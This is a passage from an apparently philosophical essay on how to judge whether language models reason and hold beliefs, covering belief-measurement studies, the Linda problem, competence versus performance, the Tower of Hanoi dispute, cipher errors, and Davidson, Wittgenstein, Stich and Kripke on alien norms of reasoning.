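Smolin and Wilder point out that without restrictions, a single number, z, could encode any behaviour. Each value of z could stand for a different list of 16 answers, so z would fit any behaviour without explaining it. Armstrong and Mindermann found the same difficulty with a planner that contains the whole policy. To avoid it, Smolin and Wilder require β to be positive, so that a stronger belief that the patient is ill always makes the model more likely to screen him.

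That requirement is reasonable, but it assumes something about what the model wants. If we replace z with 1 − z throughout and reverse the sign of every β, the formula predicts exactly the same decisions. On this reading, the model thinks that sick patients are healthy and wants to screen the healthy ones. The researchers rule this reading out by taking the model's stated probabilities at face value, so that "80 per cent" expresses a strong belief that the patient is ill. They therefore interpret both the model's words and its goals with some charity before they measure anything. If a model always overstated its beliefs by the same amount, the method would not detect the misreporting, and the model would appear to have unusually strict cut-offs in its decisions.

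Smolin and Wilder's predictions did not noticeably improve when they allowed a second latent number or replaced the formula with a more flexible curve, so those restrictions mattered little. It is harder to assess the effect of keeping only cases in which software could read all 16 outputs, which excluded 37 per cent of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B. If a model sometimes fails to give a usable answer because it has lost track of the task, the score leaves out some of its worst incoherence. This hardly matters for the strongest models, which gave readable answers in nearly every case. The method also covers only yes-or-no matters and single decisions, so it does not test whether a belief lasts through a long task.

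### Branching a line of reasoning

The different answers the two users got about Balzac's wedding raised the question of whether beliefs belong to the network or to a single conversation. Smolin and Wilder tested this by letting a model begin to reason about a case and then having it continue from the same point several times.

For each of 30 cases in each domain, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 wrote five separate pieces of reasoning. Each model was then asked for a probability five times from the end of each piece, which produced 750 probabilities per model in each domain. If a model has one fixed belief about a patient, its answers should not depend on which piece of reasoning they follow. But if the reasoning changes the belief, the five answers that follow the same piece should be closer to one another than to the other answers about that patient.

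A model's answers about the same case were closer to each other when they followed the same piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in those answers came from differences between the pieces of reasoning, and the other half came from differences between answers that followed the same piece. In a further experiment with all 16 outputs, a model's answers could still be predicted to some extent from answers that followed a different piece of reasoning, though usually less well than from answers that followed the same one. So the network seems to have a general leaning about each patient, and a particular conversation can shift it somewhat in either direction.

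This affects how we should understand variation between attempts. Suppose a model reasons about our patient on Monday, puts his chance of kidney disease at 20 per cent, and advises against screening. On Tuesday it starts again, considers his age first, puts the chance at 45 per cent, and recommends the test. Hägele and colleagues would count the difference as variance. But a doctor who continued Monday's conversation could find that the model gave the same advice each time she asked and turned down a bet on the disease at even odds, consistent with its 20 per cent estimate.

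## When an apparent error comes from the test or from the system's task

Zhu and Griffiths found that language models break the rules of probability in much the same way people do. By then, psychologists and philosophers had argued for decades about what such mistakes show about people. Some took them as evidence that human reasoning is faulty. Others thought the experimenters had asked unclear questions or marked the answers by the wrong standard. Researchers now have a similar argument about language models, and some of the older points apply to models better than others.

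### Linda

In 1983, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known of these experiments. They described a woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and who cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student. They asked whether it is more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. About 85 per cent of the students in one version chose the second. But every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second cannot be more probable than the first. In general, P(A and B) ≤ P(A).

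The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer objected to the standard. In everyday speech, "probable" can mean plausible, or well supported by what the listener has just heard, and a listener who assumes that the description of Linda is there for a reason may well take the question that way. Gigerenzer also pointed out that some statisticians apply probability only to frequencies and deny that a single case such as Linda's has a probability. When Klaus Fiedler instead asked how many of a hundred people who fit the description are bank tellers, and how many are feminist bank tellers, the share of participants who broke the rule fell from about nine in ten to about one in five.

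But a misunderstanding of "probable" cannot be the whole explanation. Tversky and Kahneman also asked people which of the two statements they would rather bet on. A bet pays out only if the statement is true, whatever "probable" means, and more than half still chose the feminist bank teller. Together, the results suggest that many people can apply the rule but fail to when the wording hides that one group contains the other.

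The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued in "Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?" (1981) that an experimenter might catch people in a slip or an illusion, or find that they lack some schooling, but could not show that they reason by unsound rules. A linguist works out the grammar of English from the sentences that native speakers accept, so she cannot discover that they all have the grammar wrong. Cohen thought that theories of good reasoning rest in the same way on what ordinary people accept when they think carefully, so their underlying rules must be sound.

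People can accept a bad rule even when they think carefully. A roulette player who believes that red is due after a run of black may defend this belief at length. In "Rationality and Charity" (1983), Paul Thagard and Richard Nisbett objected that strong principles of charity would keep psychologists from understanding what people do and from helping them do better. They defended a moderate principle that people should not be judged irrational without an empirically justified account of what they are doing when they depart from the standard. Tversky and Kahneman offered such an account of people's answers about Linda. They thought that people judge how closely she resembles a typical member of each group, which predicts errors about other people and groups.

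Cohen's argument does not apply to language models, because nobody derived the rules of logic or probability from what language models accept. A model's own rules could therefore be thoroughly bad. Thagard and Nisbett's principle still applies unchanged, so a critic needs more than a list of wrong answers.

### Competence and performance

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, which is what a system can do, from performance, which is what it does on a given occasion. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, restate the distinction so that it applies to machines. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches some standard of success on a task. Competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats performs well without competence, while one who knows the subject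 may panic in the exam and perform badly.

Researchers often apply this distinction to a model's successes, for instance by asking whether it had memorised the answers. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers rarely apply it to failures. Some have also used the distinction to justify ignoring language models altogether, on the ground that the models capture how people use language but not the competence behind it. Millière thinks this dismissal may be premature (*Language Models as Models of Language*, 2024).

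Millière and Rathkopf use "anthropocentric bias" to mean judging models by human standards without justifying the choice, and refusing to recognise abilities that differ from ours. One form, which they call auxiliary oversight, is assuming that whenever a model fails a task, it lacks the ability being tested. They describe several other possible causes of failure.

A test may require an ability besides the one it is meant to measure. Hu and Frank compared two ways of testing whether a model is sensitive to grammar. They could ask it which is better English, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", or check which sentence it gave a higher probability. The second method often gave better results, because a model can be sensitive to grammar without being good at answering questions about it.

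The model may also have too little computation available. Geiping and colleagues built an experimental model that refines its internal state a chosen number of times before it answers. In one question, someone putting glow sticks into jars has to buy larger jars because something was too big. The model has to say what was too big. After a few rounds of refinement it favours "jars", but after more rounds it favours the correct answer, "glow sticks".

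An error may also occur because one process inside the network interferes with another. Researchers have trained small networks on clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 = 2. Such a network can develop a general method of adding while it still answers partly from memorised examples, and it does badly on new sums until further training removes the memorised answers.

The other form of bias, mechanistic chauvinism, is concluding that a model lacks an ability because it gets the right answers by a method unlike ours. Millière and Rathkopf think that having the ability depends on whether the method is general. A network that stores the answers to a million sums cannot add, but one with a general procedure can, even if no human has ever added that way.

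They compare this with what the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls "anthropofabulation", which means defining psychological terms by the human case while overestimating how well people do. A critic would make this mistake if she said that a model cannot reason about probability because it gets the Linda problem wrong, forgetting that most of the students Tversky and Kahneman tested did too.

### Unequal instructions

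A comparison between people and models is fair only if both get similar help. Consider the sentence "The keys that the man whom the guests know holds are rusty." To choose "are" over "is", a reader has to connect the verb with "keys" across two clauses that have their own subjects. Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than language models on difficult sentences like this. But Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When he put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on more deeply nested sentences than the people had seen.

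The examples may have taught the models the task instead of revealing an ability they already had, but the training may have done the same for the people. The original comparison was therefore no evidence that people were better.

In another dispute, it is harder to say what counts as help. Webb and colleagues gave models puzzles such as "If ABC changes to ABE, what does MNO change to?" The answer is MNQ, because the last letter moves forward two places. Models matched or beat the average person. Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, found that the models did worse, and concluded that models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in an unfamiliar list, which models do badly without a tool such as a Python interpreter. People also have to keep track of the steps, but they can look back at the printed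 alphabet.

This is a good excuse only if counting is not part of the ability under test. Millière and Rathkopf ask whether the failure comes from the parts of the system that explain its successes or from some other part. Researchers would have to look inside the network to be sure, but it would also help to ask the model for the letter two places after K in the shuffled alphabet, with no analogy to solve. If it gets this wrong but solves the puzzles when the prompt includes a number for each letter, counting was the obstacle. If it counts well and still fails the puzzles, Lewis and Mitchell are probably right.

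### When every failure has an excuse

Millière and Rathkopf define competence by what a system can do under ideal conditions, so a determined defender can always claim that the conditions were not ideal. Suppose a company says its model can do long multiplication. The model gets an answer wrong, and the company says it needed more time to reason. With more time, the model gets the next one wrong, and the company blames how the software splits numbers into tokens. After the third mistake, the company says the prompt should have included examples. Each explanation is sometimes correct. But if the company would accept no failure as evidence against its claim, a customer can't use the claim to predict how the model will handle her invoices.

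Sufficiently generous conditions would give almost any system almost any ability. For example, a program could make random moves in a sliding-tile or stacking puzzle while other software blocks the illegal ones. As long as it can get from every position to every other, it will almost certainly reach the solution eventually, even though it contains no information about how to solve the puzzle. Anyone who claims that a system has an ability therefore has to state how many attempts, how much computation and which tools it gets. Millière and Rathkopf describe the model with the glow sticks as having a latent competence that extra computation reveals. One could equally say that it can answer the question in many rounds but not in a few, and this would cover everything the experiment found.

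An excuse is more convincing if the defender names the obstacle before the test and someone can detect it separately, as with counting in the shuffled alphabet. Removing the obstacle without giving away the answers should then lead to success on new problems. Testers can also give the same help to a weak model that nobody credits with the ability. If it passes too, the help may explain the success.

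Evidence from inside the network needs similar care. Millière and Rathkopf recommend studying the network's internals as the most direct way to find out why a model failed, but they warn that researchers can find the kind of pattern they were looking for in a large network even if it contributes little to what the network does. Such a pattern is therefore not enough to show that a model that failed has a hidden ability.

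### The Tower of Hanoi

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which made a widely discussed claim about what language models cannot do. They tested models that write out reasoning before they answer, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. They used puzzles whose size they could increase without changing the rules, and software checked every move.

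In the Tower of Hanoi, a stack of disks sits on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the minimum. The models were nearly always right with five disks. They began to fail at seven or eight, and their accuracy then fell to almost zero. As they approached this point they also wrote less reasoning, although they mostly had plenty of room for more. Putting the solution method in the prompt did not help.

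In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there. The models failed with only three pairs, a version that can be solved in 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that such models do not develop a general ability to solve problems.

Lawsen (2025) replied within days in a short comment, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. Lawsen argued on several separate grounds that the tests had measured something other than reasoning.

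Output limits were one of them. Lawsen estimated that each move in the Tower of Hanoi takes about ten tokens to write, and the models could write at most about 64,000 tokens. The table shows how long the solutions become and the chance of making no mistakes if each move has a 99 per cent chance of being right.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens needed for the moves | Chance of no mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
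| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | less than 0.01% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | less than 0.01% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | less than 0.01% |

A solution for 13 disks does not fit within the models' output limit, so failure there shows nothing about reasoning, and the Apple team later dropped every puzzle with more than 12. But the models had already failed at eight disks, where the answer takes about 2,550 tokens. In the first version, Lawsen put the limit at about seven disks, assuming that models write out the whole list of moves again at every step. After readers pointed out that they don't, Lawsen argued instead that models choose to stop early, and quoted one output: "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here".

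Output limits explain some incomplete answers, but not illegal moves. Shojaee and colleagues found that with eight disks, the first mistake typically came around move 40 of 255. Shortening an answer to save space does not require putting a large disk on a small one. The objection about output limits therefore mostly fails for puzzles of eight to 12 disks.

The objection about River Crossing is correct. The puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, and the Apple team had marked models as wrong for failing to solve these cases. The revised paper keeps only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. Its results for three pairs are unaffected, because that puzzle has a solution.

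Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Nearly all the programs were correct, though Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics. Shojaee and colleagues replied that a teacher who asks a student to solve integrals by hand wants to know whether the student can do it, and software that solves them doesn't show that. Writing the program and carrying out its steps are different abilities, so both sides have a point. The program is also a standard textbook exercise, so a model could reproduce it from memory. If the model also runs the program, the success belongs to a larger system. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent as a language model plus a "harness", the code that calls its tools and tracks its progress.

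### What the reruns found

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. To test the objection about output limits, they asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, starting each request from the position the last one had reached. The model still failed at about eight disks. This is good evidence against the objection, although a model that starts partway through a solution first has to work out how far it has got.

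They also let two copies of the model take turns. This went worse, with trouble from four disks onwards. In most trials the copies made no illegal moves, but they moved disks back and forth without getting closer to a solution. Neither a lack of space nor an occasional slip can explain this behaviour.

Gemini 2.5 Pro did very well on River Crossing once the team removed the impossible puzzles. It had little trouble with small puzzles that used a two-person boat, where the models in the Apple study had failed, and it reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a four-person boat. It did worst with five pairs and a three-person boat.

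Working through the puzzles explains this pattern. If the boat has four seats, two pairs can cross and one pair can bring it back, repeatedly. Nobody is separated from their own agent, so every crossing is safe, and 100 pairs need 197 crossings. That is nearly as many moves as the Tower of Hanoi takes with eight disks, but after the first two crossings the model only has to repeat them. With five pairs and three seats, the solution is much shorter, but very few sequences work, so the model has to search for one. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of difficulty, as Lawsen had also argued.

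*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) extended the tests to nine kinds of puzzle, including Sudoku and Rubik's Cube, and to later models such as GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. Accuracy was again high on small puzzles and fell suddenly beyond some size, which differed from puzzle to puzzle. Newer models have since overtaken all of these, and the sizes at which GPT-5 Pro failed don't show where the newer ones would fail.

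The last column of the table shows that a solver that follows the correct method but slips on one move in a hundred goes from 73 per cent accuracy at five disks to 8 per cent at eight. Utsho and colleagues give the same formula themselves, but they assume that accuracy would decline gradually if a model were really following a method, and so they take a sudden fall as a sign of pattern matching. The figures make that assumption doubtful. A careful person's accuracy at writing out the moves by hand would also collapse at some number of disks, and we would say she had made a mistake, without doubting that she understood the puzzle.

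### Slips that add up

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, developed this idea into a theory of errors in long, repetitive tasks, such as adding large numbers or reversing a list. At each step, the model should attend to a few tokens and ignore the rest. Raju and Netrapalli suppose that it does this slightly inaccurately, that the inaccuracies build up as the task gets longer, and that the model outputs a wrong token when the total inaccuracy passes a threshold.

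They found that independent slips, as in the table, do not fit the data well, because the errors at different steps are related. Their own formula has two adjustable numbers: r, a rate of noise, and q, roughly the number of ways in which the output can plausibly go wrong. In the simple case where q is 2, the accuracy on a task of length c is

accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

If r is 0.0001, this gives 98 per cent for a task of length 50, 63 per cent for length 100 and 22 per cent for length 200. Accuracy stays close to perfect at first as tasks get longer and then drops quickly, although the model's method has not changed.

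Raju and Netrapalli tested the general formula on eight tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, using about 200,000 prompts. It usually fitted very well, though it was somewhat off in some cases and failed completely in one. They present their account as an alternative to the view that reasoning collapses. It would explain why the Apple team's models gained nothing from having the method in the prompt, since supplying the method does not prevent errors in carrying it out. Shojaee and colleagues also found that DeepSeek-R1 still failed when they removed the randomness from its choice of tokens. That rules out unlucky sampling, but not the errors that Raju and Netrapalli describe, which arise inside the network before any token is chosen.

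A good fit does not prove that the errors arise in this way, and other results suggest that slips explain only some of them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12. If it had been applying one method with a steady rate of slips, the number of disks should have made little difference to the first 50 moves. The two copies of Gemini that moved disks back and forth had also lost track of the plan, since their individual moves were legal. So I think the studies found a real weakness in carrying out long solutions and some evidence of poor planning, but that an accuracy curve is not enough to show a "collapse of reasoning".

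Shojaee and colleagues also suggest that models fail at River Crossing because the web probably contains few examples of the puzzle with more than two pairs. On this view, even a puzzle with a short solution is hard for a model whose training did not prepare it for that puzzle.

### Ciphers and likely sentences

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) had made this kind of explanation systematic two years earlier in *Embers of Autoregression*. They proposed that to understand a language model, one should ask what problem it was trained to solve. For the models of the time, that was mainly predicting the next word of internet text. A model trained this way should do better on common tasks than on rare ones, and better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even if the task has only one correct answer and likelihood has no bearing on it.

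Their best-known test used a cipher that moves each letter a fixed number of places through the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "cat" becomes "png". GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words, but only 13 per cent when it was an unlikely one. GPT-4 also did much better with a shift of 13, which people on web forums have long used to hide spoilers, than with other shifts that are just as easy for anyone who counts letters.

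Such an error might arise if a message ends with "the cat sat on the map". Suppose the network decodes the last letter imperfectly, so the evidence from the cipher favours "map" over "mat" by only 10 to 1. If "mat" is 100 times as common after those words, the combined odds are 10 to 1 for "mat", and the model replaces an odd but correct sentence with a familiar one.

These figures are now out of date. In 2024, members of the same team tested OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, and it did far better, particularly on unusual versions of common tasks, such as making an acronym from the second letter of each word. It was still more accurate when the answer was a likely piece of text, and it used fewer reasoning tokens to reach such answers. Developers had trained o1 to reason towards correct answers as well as to predict text, so on this approach one would expect both the improvement and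 the remaining influence of likelihood.

McCoy and colleagues intended their approach to show what is impressive about models as well as to criticize them. They point out that decoding a cipher at all is remarkable for a system that predicts words. Their account also meets Thagard and Nisbett's standard, because it describes what the model is doing when it goes wrong and predicts which other messages it will get wrong.

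### Explaining an error without excusing it

One could go further and argue that the model did nothing wrong. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi come close to this view when they blame models' apparent irrationality on the critics' choice of measure. On this view, "mat" is a good answer to a different question from the one the user asked.

But even by the standard of prediction, the best answer is "map", because when a web page gives a coded message followed by its solution, the solution is usually correct. "Mat" is at most the best guess for a predictor that decodes letters unreliably. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi discuss bounded optimality, a standard that allows for such limits and that an agent meets if it decides as well as it can with the computation available to it. GPT-4's answer might meet this standard if the model had to reply at once, but not if it had room to work through the message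 letter by letter and would have found "map" that way.

What a system's training rewarded is also different from what would be a reason for its answer now. An Englishman in Paris, for example, might look right before stepping off a kerb and nearly be hit by a car coming from the left. His upbringing fully explains the mistake, and looking right first was an excellent habit where he learned it. It was still a mistake, because he wanted to cross safely and knew he was in France. If he had not known which country he was in, looking right first would have been reasonable.

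The same questions settle the cipher case. The prompt gave the model the message, the size of the shift and an instruction to decode the message exactly. Given that task and evidence, "mat" is an error, and the training objective explains why the model made it. To call the answer rational, a defender would have to show that the model was aiming in that conversation for likely text rather than for what the user had asked for. Its training history alone cannot show this, just as the Englishman's childhood alone cannot show what he was trying to do.

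## Whether a system could reason by norms we do not share

The Englishman who looks the wrong way before crossing a street in Paris would agree at once that he had made a mistake, because he and his critics judge what he did by the same standard. It would be harder to show that someone had made a mistake if he understood the criticism and replied that his reasoning met a standard of his own. A language model might seem a likely case because no human community brought it up, though some philosophers think that a standard too different from ours would not be a standard of reasoning at all.

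Most disagreements do not come from different norms of reasoning. Suppose you and a friend have picked a basket of mushrooms and he refuses to eat them. He may believe they are poisonous, so you have different beliefs. Or he may agree that they are almost certainly safe, but want more proof than you do before he eats anything wild. You both think one should follow the evidence and avoid poison, but he gives more weight to avoiding poison, so you have different priorities among norms you share. Now suppose he agrees that every mushroom in the basket is safe and that the one in your hand came from the basket, but denies that it is safe. If he is serious and paying attention, he seems to follow a different norm of inference.

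Only a different norm of inference threatens interpretation itself. An interpreter can describe a strange belief or unusual caution in her own words. But she translates a man's word as "every" largely because he draws the conclusions from it that "every" permits. If he never draws them, she loses her reason for that translation and for thinking that he agreed with her about the basket.

### Languages nobody could translate

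Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, used a difficulty of this kind against conceptual relativism, the view that people may divide up the world by such different concepts that what is real for some is not real for others. His main argument has four steps:

1. Two people have different conceptual schemes only if their languages resist translation into each other.
2. To recognise sounds or marks as speech, an interpreter must be able to credit the speaker with fairly precise beliefs and intentions.
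3. She can credit him with such precise beliefs only if she can translate much of what he says.
4. So she could never recognise as a language something that she was wholly unable to translate.

Davidson admitted that this came close to making translatability part of the definition of a language. He wanted to conclude from an argument that any language must be translatable, so he looked for another way to identify a language that we cannot translate.

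Suppose we can translate Saturnian into English, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. Plutonian would seem to be a language we cannot understand. Davidson asked how we know that the Saturnians are translating anything. They may tell us so, but that should make us wonder whether we have translated Saturnian correctly.

Others had suggested that a language is whatever organises the world or fits experience, whether or not we can translate it. Davidson replied that one can organise a wardrobe only by arranging the things in it. Similarly, we can see that a language organises the world differently only if we already pick out many of the same things as its speakers. He also argued that a theory that fits all possible evidence is simply true, so an alien scheme would be largely true but untranslatable. But he denied that we understand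 truth in a language apart from translation. To state in English when "Schnee ist weiss" is true, we have to translate it.

This final step is open to doubt. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel imagined people whose minds never develop beyond the age of nine. They could not understand some of our physics and mathematics, and any of them who concluded that there was nothing there to understand would be wrong. We might be in the same position. Hernández Iglesias, in *Esquemas y rudimentos*, objects that Davidson's principle conflicts with explanations of how people learn languages and how languages evolve. For example, a three-year-old cannot put a lecture on inflation into her own words, although the lecturer can put what she says into his. Davidson explicitly set aside cases where translation works in only one direction, but these cases matter a good deal if machines may one day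 understand things that people cannot.

The argument is stronger as a claim about evidence. The less of a system's output we can translate, the less reason we have to think that the system is reasoning by any norm, ours or another.

Davidson also discussed languages that we can translate only in part. He thought that no general principle could settle whether speakers of such a language differ from us in their beliefs or in their concepts, just as none could for the speaker who called emeralds blue. Either way, we can make sense of an odd remark only because we understand most of what the speaker says.

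An odd inference may be a lapse, or it may show that the speaker means something different by a word. Suppose your friend agrees that every mushroom in a basket is safe, then denies that one of them is. If he does this once, he has probably stopped listening, but if he does it with every basket, he may use "every" to mean "nearly every". Davidson's argument therefore allows for a strange norm in one area of someone's thought, provided we can interpret him in others.

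### Witches and their relatives

The most famous candidates are the Azande of central Africa, whom the British anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard studied in the 1920s. He reported in 1937 that the Azande believe witches have a substance in their bodies, which sons inherit from their fathers and daughters from their mothers. A Zande clan consists of people related through the male line, so if one man in a clan is a witch, it seems that all the men in it must be. *Partial Structures and the Logic of Azande* (French 2011) quotes Evans-Pritchard's report that Azande "see the sense of this argument but they do not accept its conclusions".

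David Cooper suggested that Azande reason about witchcraft by a logic with three values: true, false and indeterminate. If the claim about inheritance is indeterminate, the contradiction disappears. Merrilee Salmon replied that on this logic, "Not all Azande are witches" would have to be indeterminate too. But Azande regard it as true, since they examine bodies after death for witchcraft substance and do not always find it. She also pointed out that when Evans-Pritchard put the argument to them, some Azande rejected a premise. They told him that the substance can be "cool" and inactive, or that only close relatives inherit it. Someone who rejects a premise because it leads to a false conclusion is using ordinary logic. Timm Triplett agrees in *Azande Logic Versus Western Logic?*, calling Zande reasoning "impeccably Aristotelian".

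In *Zande Logic and Western Logic*, Jennings takes logic to be whatever patterns of thought a society selects, and holds that Zande logic differs from ours. He treats the replies Salmon mentions as individual reactions, not as part of established Zande thought. He also holds that contradictions are unacceptable because they cause practical trouble. For example, being told that it is raining and not raining is a problem because one cannot both take an umbrella and leave it at home. The inheritance argument causes Azande no such trouble, since in practice they suspect only a known witch's close kin on his father's side.

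When a contradiction causes trouble, the Azande reject it, which is evidence against their having a separate logic. To find out whether a man has used witchcraft, they give poison to a chicken and take the answer from whether it dies. They then test a second chicken, and accept the verdict only if one bird dies and the other lives. If both die or both live, they discard the verdict as contradictory. They would have no reason to run the second test if their logic tolerated contradictions.

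The Azande could also see a contradiction that they usually had no reason to think about. When magic avenged a death by killing a supposed witch, the witch's own family had to avenge him, so his death was both a just punishment and a new crime. Families kept the names of the victims secret, so few people knew enough to notice the problem. One prince did, and French reports that when Evans-Pritchard asked him about it, he smiled and admitted that all was not well with the system.

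Roy Sorensen's *Zande Sorites* (2014) makes the Azande's attitude look familiar by treating the inheritance argument as a version of the ancient puzzle of the heap. If taking one grain from a heap of sand always leaves a heap, we can remove grains one at a time until a single grain counts as a heap. Most of us find each step reasonable, reject the conclusion, and go on talking about heaps without deciding where the argument fails. The Zande argument similarly moves from a witch to his near relatives, and from them to theirs, until it covers the whole clan.

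Peter Winch, in "Understanding a Primitive Society" (1964), thought that the comparison with science had misled Evans-Pritchard. Winch denied that Zande beliefs about witchcraft were a theory of the world. The *Synopsis of Winch* quotes him as saying that the European, "obsessed with pressing Zande thought where it would not naturally go", is the one who misunderstands. Winch fairly warns against mistaking what the beliefs are for, but he describes people with other interests, who do not follow certain arguments to the end, and gives no example of a different norm of inference. French similarly compares Zande beliefs about witchcraft with most people's beliefs about electricity, which are vague and incomplete and rarely need to be more precise or complete.

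Some critics call charity a form of intellectual imperialism because it makes foreign ways of thinking resemble the interpreter's own. Dresner (2011) replies in *The Principle of Charity and Intercultural Communication* that most of the agreement charity requires concerns everyday matters, such as whether a cat is on the table. People who agree about these can still disagree about ethics or metaphysics. Evans-Pritchard found that most Zande talk was common sense, and he could find the part about witches puzzling because he understood so much of the rest. Nearly everything in this dispute comes from his account, so the philosophers are partly arguing about how he presented what he heard.

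### Selling wood by the area

Ludwig Wittgenstein, in his *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics*, imagined people who stack wood in piles of different heights and charge by the area of ground each pile covers. They defend this by saying that anyone who buys more wood must pay more.

Suppose sellers price wood by the area a pile covers. If a pile is one metre high and covers two square metres, spreading the same logs out to half a metre high makes the pile cover four square metres and cost twice as much. Wittgenstein imagined showing the sellers something like this and having them reply that now it is a lot of wood and costs more. He concluded that we would probably say they do not mean what we mean by "a lot of wood", and that they have a different system of payment.

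Wittgenstein's imagined wood sellers, who price wood by the area it covers, differ from us in meaning and custom. Perhaps they are charging for the use of the ground. If everyone knows that a customer could double his money by spreading out his logs, and nobody bothers, they may care less about profit than we do. For the case to involve another norm of inference, they would have to mean "more wood" in our sense and still conclude that spreading the logs produces more of it. We would then expect them to spread out their firewood in a cold winter and to be surprised when it ran out as soon as before. Barry Stroud argued in "Wittgenstein and Logical Necessity" (1965) that such people become harder to understand the further we trace the consequences of what they do. They seem intelligible in a short description because it leaves most of their lives to our imagination.

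### Stich on strange minds

Stephen Stich explained this difficulty differently in *The Fragmentation of Reason* (1990). He agreed that we cannot describe very strange minds in terms of beliefs and desires, but thought that we learn little about the minds from this. On his account, when we say that someone believes snow is white, we are comparing that person's state with the one that would normally lead us to say "Snow is white." The comparison becomes less apt as the person's reasoning grows less like ours. The person's states might still take in information, affect one another and guide action, even if our words for mental states do not suit them.

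In an earlier book, Stich described Mrs T, an elderly woman who was losing her memory. She could still tell people about President McKinley's assassination, but when asked whether he was dead, she did not know. It is hard to say whether she still believed he had been assassinated. She probably did not stop believing it on any particular day, because its connections to her other beliefs weakened gradually. If so, the boundary between a strange reasoner and something that does not reason at all may also be gradual.

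Stich also denied that we should prefer our own norms of reasoning merely because they are ours. He proposed judging ways of reasoning by how well they help their users get what they value. People with different aims might then do best by reasoning differently.

This standard is hard to apply to the systems for which we would most need it. A critic has to find out what a very strange system values, but Stich has given her reason to doubt that such a system can be described as having values. She also has to distinguish unusual goals from faulty reasoning, which no one could do from the purchases of the office's ordering program. Stich makes a good case that something might reason even if we cannot say what it believes. But a thermostat also takes in information and guides what happens, so anyone who claims that a strange system is reasoning must show that some of its steps are right and others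 wrong by a standard it follows.

### Does a language model have its own world?

Two philosophers of media disagree about whether language models already have something like a conceptual scheme of their own. In *The Computational Search for Unity*, Fazi argues that a language model combines the patterns it finds in text into an internal representational reality. She calls this "a world" rather than "the world" because the model has no contact with the things words refer to.

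Denson, in *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme*, used Davidson's argument against this separate world. He argued that we can recognise that a model has made up a fact only because we take most of its output to be about the same things we talk about. He accepted that nobody can translate the numbers inside the network into sentences. But he did not count this as a failure of translation, because he saw no more reason to treat those numbers as language than to treat a brain's electrical activity as language.

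Fazi, in *A Transcendental Philosophy of Large Language Models*, replied that the error exists only for the human reader. In her view, people and machines exchange tokens but not necessarily their meaning, and an output is true for the model if it coheres with the model's own encodings. She rejected the charge of relativism, arguing that two ways of thinking can still be compared, though with difficulty, even if they may have no common measure. She counted three worlds: the human one, the machine's, and a shared one, similar to the common ground that people and visiting aliens would need to construct.

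Denson is right that we read the output as ordinary language, but finding errors in it does not show that the model shares our standards. A clock can be ten minutes slow by our standard without having a standard of its own. Fazi's position has a more serious problem. All of a model's outputs come from its own encodings, even when it dates the Sydney Harbour Bridge to 1930 in one conversation and 1932 in another. Unless she can say which outputs would fail to cohere with those encodings, the model can never be wrong in its own world. Wittgenstein made a similar point about someone who invents a private word for a sensation. Such a person has no way to check that he is using the word consistently, so whatever seems right to him is right, and he cannot be following a rule.

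### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke made the problem of rules much harder in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose a woman has never added numbers as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic then suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, which Kripke calls "quus":

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

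If Kripke's sceptic is right, the person doing the sum should have answered 5 to stay faithful to what she meant before. All her earlier sums fit both addition and the sceptic's alternative function.

Armstrong and Mindermann's observer knew only an agent's behaviour, but Kripke also lets the sceptic look into the woman's mind. She may remember learning to add two heaps of marbles by putting them together and counting. But everything she has counted so far also fits "quounting", which gives 5 if either heap contained 57 marbles or more. She may instead say that she was always disposed to answer 125. But she is also disposed to sometimes forget to carry a digit in a long sum. If her dispositions determined what she meant, the answers she gets when she forgets would be correct too, and she could never make a mistake.

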